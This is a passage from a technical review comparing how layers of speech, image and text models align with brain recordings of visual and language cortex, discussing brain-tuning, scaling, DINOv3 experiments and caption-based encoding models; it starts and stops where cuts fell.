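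The researchers averaged the vectors from the top of the model and added a linear map from that average to the person's voxels. They trained the map and the Transformer layers together to reduce the squared error of the predictions, with a separate model for each person. They then fitted ordinary encoding models to the tuned activations and tested them on a story left out of the tuning.

Brain-tuning raised the scores of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in late language regions by about 30%. Whisper's score there did not improve significantly, and no model improved in primary auditory cortex. After tuning, removing low-level features reduced the score in late language regions by a smaller share in all three models, so even Whisper's match depended less on those features. Models tuned on sound paired with the wrong stretches of brain activity did worse than the originals, so the gain depends on the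 correct recordings and not simply on more training.

*BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning a speech model on brain data with fine-tuning it on a text model's activations. The speech model was WavLM base-plus, read out at its ninth layer, and the brain data came from three people. Fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, here 166,000. Tuning on brain data raised the average score across the cortex by 12.5%. Tuning WavLM to reproduce LLaMA's activations, without brain data, raised it by 11.1%. Most of the improvement was therefore available from the text model, which suggests that the original WavLM mainly lacked information about words and their meanings.

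Despite these gains, predictions got worse in early auditory cortex. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the small share of auditory cortex voxels in the tuning data, at most 2,700 of more than 80,000. When they tuned models on auditory cortex alone, the average gain there was 5.5%, compared with 4% after tuning on the whole cortex, but the gain elsewhere fell from 13% to 11%.

Tuning a model on one person's brain data also improves its predictions for other people. Each of Vattikonda and colleagues' models improved predictions for the other two people by at least 7%. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned each model on data from three people at once. Scores in language regions rose by up to 50%. For people whose data were not used in tuning, the tuned models matched the original models' best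 score with about a fifth as much fMRI data. Predictions also improved for 16 other people listening to a different story. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports a benefit across recording methods too.

### How brain-tuning moves the best layer

Brain-tuning changes the late layers most. Vattikonda and colleagues found that tuning on the whole cortex made word meanings easier to recover from WavLM's activations, especially in the deeper layers, while sound frequencies became harder to recover there. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar rise in semantic content in their fine-tuning test. In speech models, similar-sounding words are normally represented much closer together than synonyms, and Moussa and colleagues found that this gap narrowed in the late layers of the tuned models.

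*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) measured how these changes affect the layer profile. It tested wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT before and after tuning, using the same eight listeners as the first brain-tuning study.

| Region | Original models | Brain-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Late language regions | Peak in the upper-middle layers, with the last layers about as low as the early ones | Scores mostly rise with depth, with the late layers best |
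| Primary auditory cortex | Peak around the middle, with the early layers close behind | Similar peak, with lower scores in the upper-middle and late layers |

In the original models, the same layer best predicted both primary auditory cortex and language regions, so there was little correspondence between layers and regions. In the tuned models, late layers best predicted language regions, while earlier layers still best predicted primary auditory cortex. A clear correspondence can therefore depend on how a model was trained, even when its architecture and input are the same.

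A speech model's best layer for language regions can therefore change even when the modality doesn't. Moussa and Toneva show the profiles as curves and do not name the exact layers, but Vaidya and colleagues' data give a rough limit on the shift. The original HuBERT peaked at layer 9 of 12 in those data, so the best layer could move up by at most three layers, or .25 of the model's depth. The gap between text and speech models in Cheng and colleagues' fMRI data was .32, so the two effects could be similar in size.

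That does not mean training explains the gap between modalities. Brain-tuning moves the peak of speech models later, but their peak was already later than that of most text models before tuning, and ordinary speech models never learn from brain recordings. One would also expect a late peak from the study's design, because the researchers attached the fMRI predictions to the top of the network and so trained the late layers most directly to match the brain.

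A more informative experiment would attach the fMRI predictions to different layers, in both a speech model and a text model, and measure brain alignment at every layer each time. If alignment always peaked around the layer where the predictions were attached, the training target would largely determine the best layer. If the speech model's peak stayed later than the text model's wherever the predictions were attached, that would support an effect of modality.

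## Image models: which ones best predict visual cortex, and from which layers

The layer of an image model that best predicts visual cortex depends on the region. Early layers best predict early visual cortex, and later layers best predict higher visual areas. It is hard to name a single best model because large convolutional networks and large vision Transformers now score almost the same, and several very different models often tie for the highest score.

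### Scores level off with more training

Gokce and colleagues scored more than 600 image models on eight datasets: three of electrode recordings from monkeys, two of fMRI, two of EEG and one of MEG. Most of the models were trained to name the object in a picture. Five of the six model designs were convolutional, and the sixth was a vision Transformer. The models had from about 150,000 to 304 million parameters and were trained on between 565 and 1.4 million pictures. The researchers also added twelve public models, some much larger, trained on up to 2.2 billion pictures.

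The researchers used the training data to choose a layer for each brain region, and kept that layer for all later tests. A model's scores for V1 and for a face area can therefore come from different layers.

To see how scores change with scale, they fitted a curve of the form

S = E − A · (X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the score and X is the number of training pictures, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. A, λ and α are fitted constants. As X grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches E, the plateau. Scores levelled off on all eight datasets. Adding pictures helped more than adding parameters, and the benefit of extra parameters ran out sooner. The twelve public models fell along the same curves, although the researchers had not used them in the fitting.

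A network's design matters most when there is little training data. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops and with stages named after areas of visual cortex, scored well after very little training, while vision Transformers lagged. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately that an edge on the left resembles an edge on the right. The gap narrowed with more training pictures, and vision Transformers could overtake CORnet-S.

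The training objective also makes little difference at large scale. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabeled pictures, while OpenAI's CLIP learns to match pictures to captions. All three reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

Among models trained to name objects, the more accurate ones also predicted the brain better, especially in higher areas. In the largest monkey dataset, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its brain-prediction score was .62 in V1, .78 in V4 (an intermediate area) and .82 in inferior temporal cortex (a higher area that responds to objects).

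Fine-tuning on brain recordings raised scores slightly beyond the plateau. For a small vision Transformer, the average score across datasets rose from .529 to .535, a much smaller gain than the 30% that brain-tuning gave some speech models in language regions. The convolutional models ConvNeXt and ResNet gained little or nothing. Gokce and colleagues kept the layer used for each region fixed, so the experiment does not show whether fine-tuning moves the best layer in image models as it does in speech models.

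### Different leaders on different datasets

Gokce and colleagues also tested three other kinds of model: a large ResNet with extra training on pictures altered to fool it; Qwen3-VL, which takes both pictures and text; and V-JEPA 2, a video model. Their overall scores were close, but the ResNet did best on the electrode and EEG datasets, while Qwen3-VL did best on fMRI and MEG.

The researchers relate this to brain regions, since the electrode recordings mostly cover early areas and the fMRI data include many higher ones. This is plausible because a network that resists small alterations has to rely on stable edges and shapes. But the electrode recordings also come from monkeys, and two of the three sets include inferior temporal cortex. The species or the recording method could explain part of the difference. Comparing the two models region by region within one fMRI dataset would be more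 convincing.

The choice of layer can also determine which family of models predicts brain responses better. In *Visio-Linguistic Brain Encoding*, Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022) found that image Transformers predicted fMRI responses to photographs less well than convolutional networks did. However, they compared the best layer of each convolutional network with only the last layer of each Transformer. This put the Transformers at a disadvantage, because the paper's layer-by-layer results show that their lower layers predicted early visual areas better than their higher layers did.

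Even when researchers choose every model's layers the same way, the top models are often tied. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) scored 47 image and video models on fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. V-JEPA 2 had the highest average score, followed closely by two versions of CLIP (one convolutional, one a Transformer) and a model trained to reconstruct scenes in 3D.

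A model counted as tied with the top model if its average score fell within the 95% confidence interval for the top model's average, calculated by repeatedly resampling the ten participants. In most regions, several models tied with the top one. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, which makes it hard to distinguish between these models.

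The weakest group in the study was 26 networks with the same convolutional design, all trained on pictures of indoor scenes but each for a different task. CLIP's convolutional version has a similar design but came near the top. It learned from 400 million varied pictures with captions, so its data, its objective or both could explain the gap.

Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test, checking whether the model layer chosen for a brain region had the same pattern of similarity to other people's brain regions as the region itself. For example, activity in one person's V1 resembles activity in another person's V1 and V2 more than activity in distant areas. No model matched these patterns as well as other people's brains did, and V-JEPA 2 did poorly for most regions despite its high scores. With linear regression, its layers predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. The layer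 that best predicts V1 can therefore be a good predictor of visual cortex in general without having much in common with V1 in particular.

### From early layers in V1 to late layers in higher areas

Several studies using different methods agree that lower layers best match early visual cortex and later layers best match higher visual cortex. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) matched each voxel to the most similar layer in five 12-layer models that use attention. Lower layers matched early visual cortex in all five. Higher visual cortex matched layers 10 and 11 (relative depth .83 to .92) better than layer 12, probably because the last layer specialises in the model's own task, as already suggested for text and speech models.

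In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), early visual areas matched the shallowest layers best, and the match declined with depth. The lateral occipitotemporal cortex, on the side of the brain towards the back, matched late layers best. A third group of areas matched features from several depths, with no single best depth.

Neighbouring areas can also share a layer. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) describes an entry to Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares networks with recordings from visual cortex. The entry's developers tried every layer on the public part of the benchmark and chose the same one for V1, V2 and V4, and a later one for inferior temporal cortex.

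### Region-layer correspondence in DINOv3

These studies used already trained models, which differ in many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to find out what makes a model correspond to the brain. DINOv3 is a vision Transformer that learns without labels. A "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, which is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the student.

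The largest version has 7 billion parameters and 40 layers and learned from 1.7 billion pictures. The researchers compared it with fMRI recordings from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and with MEG recordings from four other people who looked at pictures of objects. Besides the encoding score, they used two measures:

- The spatial score uses fMRI. The researchers found the best of 22 sampled layers for each brain region, then correlated that layer's depth with the region's distance from V1.
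- The temporal score uses MEG. They found the time at which each layer predicted brain activity best, then correlated that time with the layer's depth.

The spatial score was .38, so regions farther from V1 tended to have later best layers, but distance accounts for only about 14% of the variation (.38² ≈ .14). One reason may be that the researchers measured distance in a straight line through the brain, which they call a coarse approximation of a region's place in the visual hierarchy. Two regions can be equally far from V1 but at different stages of processing.

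The temporal score was much higher. The main text twice gives it as .96, but a figure caption gives .84. The caption may contain a copying error, because the paper also reports .84 for a different correlation, between the timing of a brain response and how early in training the model learns to predict it. With either value, early layers clearly match early brain responses and deep layers match later ones.

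Both scores measure whether the best layers come in the expected order, not how far apart they are. The spatial score could be 1 even if the best layers ran only from a relative depth of .4 in V1 to .5 in prefrontal cortex.

### What training adds

Before training, the spatial and temporal scores were negative. The deepest layers of a network with random weights best matched fast, low-level brain responses, the reverse of the usual order. The network therefore learns the usual correspondence through training. Similarly, audio networks lost it when Tuckute and colleagues shuffled their weights.

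The temporal score reached half its final value after only about 0.7% of training, the encoding score after 2% and the spatial score after 4%. Encoding scores rose first in V1 and V2 and last in prefrontal areas. The farther a region was from V1, the longer its encoding score took to reach half its final value (a correlation of .91). A model with little training could therefore predict early visual cortex well and higher areas poorly, whatever its design.

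Raugel and colleagues then varied the size of the model while keeping the pictures and the number of training steps the same.

| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Layers | Average encoding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 12 | .096 |
| Base | 86 million | 12 | .101 |
| Large | 300 million | 24 | .105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 32 | .107 |

These scores are low because they average over many voxels that respond weakly to pictures. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was .09 and the best voxel scored .45. Making the model about 50 times larger raised the score by only .011, which fits the plateau that Gokce and colleagues found. Most of that gain was in higher areas, including parts of prefrontal cortex, while V1 and V2 improved little. Larger models also had higher spatial and temporal scores, although these were noisier.

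Finally, the researchers trained three copies of the 24-layer model on 10 million pictures each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. Training made all three more similar to the brain on all three measures. The copy trained on ordinary photographs did best on each measure, with an advantage in both V1 and prefrontal cortex. Since design, size and number of pictures were the same, the kind of picture explains the difference. Models of the same modality can therefore differ in how closely their layers follow the brain's order just because they learned from different images.

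All of these experiments used one family of models, but Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in a wider range of models in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*. They mainly asked whether brain activity resembles the error signals that train a network, but first they repeated the layer analysis with a small DINOv3. Among the third of regions that the model predicted best, the correlation between a region's distance from V1 and the depth of its best layer was .35. The order also appeared when they combined eight vision models, including two convolutional networks and three models trained on pictures and text.

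In their MEG results, all twelve layers of the small DINOv3 reached about the same maximum score, .079, but the early layers reached it sooner after the picture appeared. Choosing a single best layer by maximum score can therefore be misleading, because the layers differ mainly in timing.

### An EEG comparison in which early layers win

*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, September 2026) tested six convolutional networks and two vision Transformers on EEG recordings from ten people. Early layers predicted the recordings best in all eight models, which at first sight suggests that image models do have one best layer. The study fitted its encoding models on responses to 16,540 pictures and tested them on 200 others, each shown 80 times to every participant. It averaged each layer's correlation over 17 electrodes at the back of the head and used the highest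 value at any moment as the layer's score.

Each layer of a vision Transformer produces one vector per image patch and an extra vector, called the class token, that collects information about the whole image. The researchers tried fitting the regression to the class token alone, the average of the patch vectors, the class token with that average, and the class token with every patch vector kept separate.

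| Model | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Second pooling layer | .654 |
| VGG-16 | Second pooling layer | .646 |
| ResNet-50 | Second of four blocks | .653 |
| MoCo-v1 | Second of four blocks | .646 |
| CLIP, convolutional | Second of four blocks | .638 |
| CORnet-S | "V2", the second of four stages | .636 |
| DINOv2, class token only | Block 3 of 12 | .448 |
| DINOv2, every patch | Block 2 of 12 | .660 |
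| CLIP, Transformer, class token only | Block 3 of 12 | .448 |
| CLIP, Transformer, every patch | Block 2 of 12 | .629 |

The Transformers do about as well as the convolutional networks when every patch is kept separate, but score far lower when only the class token or an average of the patches is used. Averaging discards information about where things are in the picture, and early visual cortex is sensitive to position. A researcher who used only the class token could wrongly conclude that Transformers are poor models of early vision. The choice between these features hardly changed the best layer, which stayed between blocks 2 and 4, at a relative depth of .17 to .33.

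Training objective made little difference to which layer best predicted visual cortex. ResNet-50 and MoCo-v1 share an architecture, but ResNet-50 was trained to classify objects and MoCo-v1 was trained without labels. Both peaked at the second block, with nearly equal scores. The convolutional CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, also peaked there.

The peaks in early layers reflect the time of measurement more than vision as a whole. The highest correlations came 60 to 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, at electrodes over the back of the head, when the signal mostly reflects early visual processing. Baghel and colleagues kept each layer's highest value at any time, which favored layers that match early visual cortex.

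After about 200 milliseconds, the deep layers of the convolutional networks predicted the EEG poorly, while the deep blocks of the Transformers still did comparatively well, especially when every patch was kept. Baghel and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks lose useful information because they must reduce each picture to one of 1,000 categories. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the deep layers of MoCo-v1 and the convolutional CLIP also predicted the later EEG poorly, and neither model had learned to sort pictures into categories. The results fit better with the fact that convolutional networks shrink the grid of positions from stage to stage, whereas these Transformers keep every patch until the end.

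When the researchers combined all the layers of each model, AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored highest of the eight at .677, and the Transformer version of CLIP scored lowest at .640, even when all its patches were used. This ranking is consistent with the strong results of newer models on fMRI, because a score taken at the peak of the EEG response depends little on how well a model predicts higher areas.

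### Does the best layer stay the same in another dataset?

If each region has its own best layer, that layer should also predict other recordings of the same region well. Gokce and colleagues compared the Natural Scenes Dataset with a second fMRI dataset and with monkey recordings for early, middle (such as V3 and V4) and high visual areas.

To measure agreement between datasets, the researchers ranked the layers within each model from best to worst and correlated the ranks. They also correlated the scores themselves.

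| Areas | Ranks, human fMRI and human fMRI | Scores, human fMRI and human fMRI | Ranks, human fMRI and monkey electrodes | Scores, human fMRI and monkey electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | .83 | .92 | .54 | .77 |
| Middle | .89 | .95 | .68 | .92 |
| High | .88 | .94 | .83 | .96 |

The ranks for early and middle areas agree much less between humans and monkeys than the scores do. An invented example with five layers shows how this can happen.

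| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in dataset A | .30 | .50 | **.52** | .51 | .49 |
| Score in dataset B | .28 | .50 | .48 | .49 | **.51** |
| Rank in dataset A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rank in dataset B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The correlation between the two rows of scores is .97, because both datasets have a poor first layer and four good ones. But the correlation between the ranks is exactly 0, because ranks treat a gap of .01 between two layers the same as a gap of .20. The best layer moves from layer 3 to layer 5, a shift of .4 in relative depth, although no layer's score changes by more than .04.

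The second reason is that Gokce and colleagues pooled the layers of many models in each correlation. A weak model has low scores at most of its layers in both datasets, which raises the agreement between scores. It does not affect the ranks, because each model's layers are ranked only against each other. So part of the high agreement between scores may come from differences between models rather than between layers.

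The human and monkey data differ in species, recording method and pictures. The pictures are the least likely cause of the lower agreement, because the two fMRI datasets also used different pictures and still agreed. All these figures come from regression scores. Gokce and colleagues also plotted RSA and CKA scores for each layer of a small vision Transformer, but did not calculate how well those scores agree between datasets.

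For an image model, a range of depths for a named brain region is more reliable than one exact layer. These ranges can be far apart within a single model. In the 12-layer models that researchers matched voxel by voxel, the lower layers corresponded to early visual cortex, and layers 10 and 11 to higher visual cortex. That spread is probably wider than the average gap of .32 between text and speech models in Cheng and colleagues' fMRI data. A best layer averaged over all of visual cortex would depend on the mix of voxels, so it would be a poor figure to compare with the best layer of a text or speech model.

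## Image and text models tested on responses to the same images

In the largest comparison of image and text models on the same brain recordings, text models matched the brain best in their middle layers and image models in their late layers. This is weak evidence for an effect of modality, because each peak is an average over brain regions that match different layers. Text models also scored higher than image models on responses to photographs in this comparison, but other studies of the same photographs found the opposite in most visual areas. Text models still predict responses in higher visual cortex almost as well as image models, probably because captions name the things these areas respond to.

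### 630 models and the same photographs

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 image models with 36 text models. The image models were convolutional networks, Transformers and mixtures of the two, with 1.3 million to 1 billion parameters. The text models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The brain data were fMRI recordings of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

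The photographs in that dataset come from COCO, a public collection in which online workers described each picture in a sentence. The people in the scanner saw only the pictures. The image models received the same pictures, while the text models received one caption for each, inside a short request to consider the image it describes. For the text models, the researchers kept each layer's vector at the last token.

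Shen and colleagues divided each model's layers into eight equal segments and averaged the CKA scores within each. Image models' scores rose gradually with depth and peaked in the last three segments (relative depth above .625). Text models' scores peaked in the third to fifth segments (.25 to .625) and then stayed fairly level. Text models' scores were also higher overall than image models'.

The researchers then grouped the cortex into seven networks and compared two depths. The default mode network is active during rest and when people follow a story. The limbic network here covers the underside of the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes.

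| | Second segment | Sixth segment |
|---|---|---|
| Image models | Low in every network, slightly higher in the visual one | Much higher in the visual network, lower elsewhere |
| Text models | Higher overall, especially in the limbic and default mode networks | More even across networks, still strong in the limbic and default mode ones |

Models that did better at their own tasks also had higher brain scores. Brain scores had a correlation of .53 with accuracy at naming objects for image models, and .89 with a combined score on reasoning and knowledge tests for text models. Shen and colleagues suggest that language is more abstract than vision and so pushes models more strongly towards the brain's solutions.

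The two correlations are hard to compare because the tasks differ and many of the 36 text models are closely related. Each model's brain score in these correlations was also an average over the 5% of regions (nine of 180) that it matched best in the sixth segment. Those regions probably differ between image and text models, and the sixth segment is within the image models' peak but past that of the text models.

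### Why did text models score higher?

It would be surprising if a one-sentence caption matched responses to a photograph better than the photograph itself, so the result may be due to the measure. Standard CKA can give unrelated activations a score above zero, especially when they have many dimensions, and Shen and colleagues describe no correction for this. They also report no chance level, such as the score after shuffling the pictures, and no scores for untrained copies of the 630 models. Larger text models usually have wider layers and better task scores, so the same bias could strengthen the correlation of .89.

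Dimension cannot be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues found that scores in two families of models rose during training while the width of the layers stayed the same.

The kind of CKA matters too. Shen and colleagues define the similarity of pictures i and j as

K(i, j) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two activation vectors and σ is a width that the researchers choose. With σ = 28, two pictures at a distance of 28 have a similarity of .61, and two at a distance of 100 have a similarity of .002. If nearly all the pictures are that far apart, in the model and in the brain region, each picture resembles only itself in both tables. The tables then match almost perfectly, whatever the pictures show. A score can therefore depend on how large a model's activations are, unless researchers first put all models on a common scale, which Shen and colleagues do not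 describe doing.

The ranking of the models hardly changed across the eleven widths tested between 20 and 100, but the ranking of brain regions did. When the width increased from 28 to 68, V1's relative score fell more than any other region's, while the relative scores of limbic regions rose. A strong match with the limbic network is suspicious in any case, because much of that network lies near the sinuses and ear canals, where air weakens the fMRI signal.

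The results were almost identical in all four people, with correlations between people of .997 or higher for text models. This agreement does not rule out a bias from the models, which would be the same for everyone.

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* is a useful check because it used the same dataset and map of 180 regions. It compared 37 Transformers with all eight participants using RSA, and tested the scores against shuffled data. Image models matched early visual cortex, scene-selective areas on the underside of the brain, and the lateral occipitotemporal cortex. Text models trained to predict the next word scored near zero or below in early visual cortex and the scene-selective areas. They scored higher than image models only in the lateral area, which responds to bodies, movement and social scenes.

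Encoding scores also favour image models. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 photographs from the same dataset and also recorded responses to them in six macaques. For 13 image models and 16 text models, they fitted encoding models on half of the photographs and tested them on the other half. They gave the text models five captions per photograph and averaged the resulting vectors.

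| Region | Image models | Text models |
|---|---|---|
| Human higher visual cortex | .365 | .332 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | .441 | .338 |
| Human early visual cortex | .335 | .178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | .341 | .107 |

Image models score higher than text models in every row, though only slightly in human higher visual cortex. The low scores of text models in early visual cortex suggest that the regression can't fit just anything, since it would then have done well there too. Shen and colleagues found higher overall scores for text models, but this is therefore probably due to their measure or to regions outside visual cortex.

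### What averaging does to each peak

The late peak of image models depends on which brain regions are averaged, because early visual cortex (V1 to V4) matches early layers and higher areas match late ones. V1 to V4 are only four of the 180 regions, so they have little weight in an average over the whole cortex.

It is unclear whether Shen and colleagues' layer profile covers all 180 regions or only the nine that scored best in the sixth segment. If it covers only those nine, the late peak is partly a result of choosing regions that matched a late segment.

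The text models' best-predicting layer depends on which token's vector is used to represent the caption. Shen and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the template around the caption and is the same for every picture. At the input, its vector contains nothing about the caption, and attention adds that information layer by layer. Using this token could therefore produce low scores in the first layers.

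The RSA comparison of 37 Transformers showed a different profile, in which text models already matched the lateral area at their first layer. Their scores then rose and levelled off, so no single layer was meaningfully the best. Across models, the first-layer score correlated at .97 with the height of the plateau. Much of the match therefore seems to come from which words are in the caption, with later layers adding less.

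A model's profile can change with training. In the Pythia text models, Shen and colleagues found that scores in the fourth to sixth segments rose over the first 10% of training and then fell moderately, while scores in the last two segments kept rising. A comparison between modalities could therefore give a different result if the text models had trained for less time.

### Predicting visual cortex from captions

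A text model's vector for a picture's caption predicts how visual cortex responds to the picture, even though the model was trained only on text. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in all eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*. They used the text model MPNet, which turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and averaged its vectors for each picture's five COCO captions. An encoding model fitted to these averaged vectors predicted responses to 515 new pictures across much of higher visual cortex.

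The encoding model also worked for sentences that the researchers made up. When they compared its predictions for five sentences about people and five about places, the differences fell in the areas known to respond most to faces and bodies or to places. They also predicted a caption vector from brain activity and searched 3.1 million captions for the nearest match. That caption was often a good description of what the person had seen.

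MPNet's training helps explain why it succeeded while next-word models scored near zero. Its developers fine-tuned it to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene, and the training data included COCO captions. Captions of two pictures of people skiing therefore get similar vectors, just as the pictures evoke similar responses in higher visual cortex.

The kind of caption also matters. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) compared COCO captions with captions from five models for 906 photographs that all eight people had seen. For one photograph, the COCO caption mentions only a train on tracks in the country, while the longest machine caption adds the colours of the locomotive and tanker cars, the hills, the sky and the power lines.

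They passed every caption through five text models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.1, and two newer models, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, whose developers had fine-tuned them to represent the meaning of whole passages. The table gives the estimated encoding scores with Qwen3 Embedding.

| Areas that respond to | COCO caption | Best machine caption | Captions written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | .34 | .37 | Qwen2.5-VL |
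| Faces | .29 | .31 | Pixtral |
| Places | .32 | .36 | Molmo |

The best captions for all three areas average 28 to 37 words, compared with 11 for COCO. With these captions, the text models scored almost as well as image models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The two newer text models did better than BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1.

Detail explains only part of the gain. Bavaresco and colleagues used one random COCO caption per picture. When they averaged the vectors of all five captions, as Doerig and colleagues had done, the score rose to about the level of the machine captions. Online workers sometimes write careless or clumsy captions, and averaging removes some of that noise. But it also adds detail, because five people rarely mention exactly the same things.

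### Meaning, or a list of what is in the picture?

To explain these predictions, Doerig and colleagues propose that the visual system turns a picture into a rich description of the scene, including how its parts relate, in a format similar to a text model's. A simpler explanation is that higher visual areas respond to things such as faces, bodies, places and food, and a caption lists which of them are in the picture.

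Doerig and colleagues tested the simpler explanation by giving MPNet only part of the information. Full captions matched higher visual cortex better than the nouns alone, the verbs alone or a list of the object categories in the picture. Full captions also did better than an average of vectors for the separate words, so processing the words together helps.

Word order, however, made little difference. MPNet's vectors for scrambled captions correlated at .91 with those for the originals and matched the brain about equally well. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (McMahon, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the match depends strongly on the nouns. These results suggest that the match comes mostly from which things appear together, which is more information than a list of categories, and hardly at all from who is doing what to whom.

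Conwell and colleagues found that captions also predict macaque inferior temporal cortex well, with a score of .338. Macaques have no language, so this is evidence against the idea that captions predict human visual cortex only because language has reshaped it. The result also makes silent captioning an unlikely explanation. The people in the scanner had to say whether they had seen each picture before and might have described it to themselves, but the macaques only had to keep their eyes on a point.

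Conwell and colleagues then predicted human responses from macaque responses, the best image model and the best text model combined. Of the variance that the three explained, 67% was shared between the macaques and at least one of the models. The image model alone explained 18.4%, and the text model alone explained 14.6%. If language were the main difference between human and macaque visual cortex, the text model alone should have explained more than the image model alone.

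The monkey results show that language is not necessary for the match, but it could still contribute in humans. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, argue that it does, based partly on data from people with brain lesions. In the comparison with macaques, text models also had a slight advantage in the more forward and lateral parts of human visual cortex, including an area that responds to bodies.

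Captions also leave out visual information that higher visual cortex retains. Doerig and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on about 48,000 pictures to predict MPNet's vectors for their captions. The trained networks matched the brain better than the caption vectors did, perhaps because they kept details such as where things are in the picture. They also matched it better than identical networks trained to name object categories, so the caption vectors contain useful information beyond category names.

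These networks also outperformed nearly all of 13 well-known image models, but that result is less convincing because Doerig and colleagues mostly compared the layer just before each model's output, which is often not the layer that best matches the brain.

The balance between visual detail and described content seems to shift along the visual pathway. Saha, Chadha and Khosla (2024), in *Modeling the Human Visual System*, divided each picture into 64 squares and captioned each one separately, so the text also carried information about position. Models given the picture still did best in early and middle areas, while detailed captions and pretrained image models did best in higher ones. The researchers distinguish three zones: one responds to visual features that captions miss, one to meaningful details in particular places, and one to the overall content of the scene.

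Two other findings fit both explanations. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), people judged the similarity of pictures and of sentences, and both sets of judgements matched activity in much the same high-level visual areas. Two pictures with similar contents would produce this result even if these areas only registered what the pictures showed. Gallant Lab's *Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned at the border* (2021) reports that categories represented just behind the front edge of visual cortex when people see them are represented just in front of that edge when they come up in language. This suggests that visual cortex borders areas that represent the meanings of words, but not that it represents those meanings itself.

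The simpler explanation therefore accounts for most of the evidence, if the list includes the setting and which things occur together. A more decisive test would use pairs of pictures with the same contents in different relations, such as a dog chasing a child and a child chasing a dog. The case for something like meaning would be much stronger if a text model sensitive to word order predicted the difference between the responses in higher visual cortex and an image model could not.

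### The best layer when text models read captions

Doerig and colleagues used only MPNet's final vector, so their study does not compare layers. Bavaresco and colleagues compared the layers of their two best text models, Qwen3 Embedding (36 layers) and KaLM Embedding (48 layers).

| Measure and areas | Qwen3 Embedding, best layer | Relative depth | KaLM Embedding, best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
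| Encoding score, all three areas | 26–29 | .72–.81 | 31–35 | .65–.73 |
| RSA, faces and bodies | 24 | .67 | 24–34 | .50–.71 |
| RSA, places | 31 | .86 | 46 | .96 |

With RSA, the best layer for place regions is much later than the best layer for face and body regions, and layers that match one group well match the other poorly. Encoding scores show no such split, so brain region seems to matter here only with RSA.

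Both models' encoding scores peak just after the last stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues had found that encoding scores and intrinsic dimension peaked close together when people listened to stories. The similar result for captions is notable because the people in the scanner saw no words, but it covers only two models.

The encoding peaks of these two text models fall above .625, the range where Shen and colleagues found the peaks of image models. One likely reason is that fine-tuning trained Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding to summarise a whole passage, which may keep useful information in their late layers. The two studies differ in their measure, brain regions and captions, so they cannot show how much of the shift comes from training. They do show that text models can peak as late as image models on responses to the same set of photographs.

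## Training objective and modality compared on the same video clips

Differences between text and image models could come from their training objectives, since most text models learn to predict the next word and most image models do not. Tests without brain data support this idea. In one, an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture behaved more like a text model than like other image models. The evidence from brain recordings is weaker. In the closest comparison so far, the best-predicting layers of two related video models trained on different tasks were only three apart out of 40.

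### Six models and 102 silent clips

Han, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of modality and training objective on representational alignment*, tried to separate the effects of modality and training objective. They used fMRI recordings of ten people from the BOLD Moments Dataset, which Höfling and colleagues also used. Each person had watched each of 102 silent three-second clips ten times.

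Two of the six models take only text, so the researchers gave them the longest of five written captions for each clip. The other four received 32 frames from the clip. The researchers compared each model with 20 brain regions using RSA and divided the scores by the noise ceiling. They sampled only three layers per model, at relative depths of about 0.25, at or just under 0.5, and 1.0.

| Model | Input | Training objective | Parameters | Change from middle to last layer |
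|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Images | Classification | 25 million | Better, especially in early visual areas |
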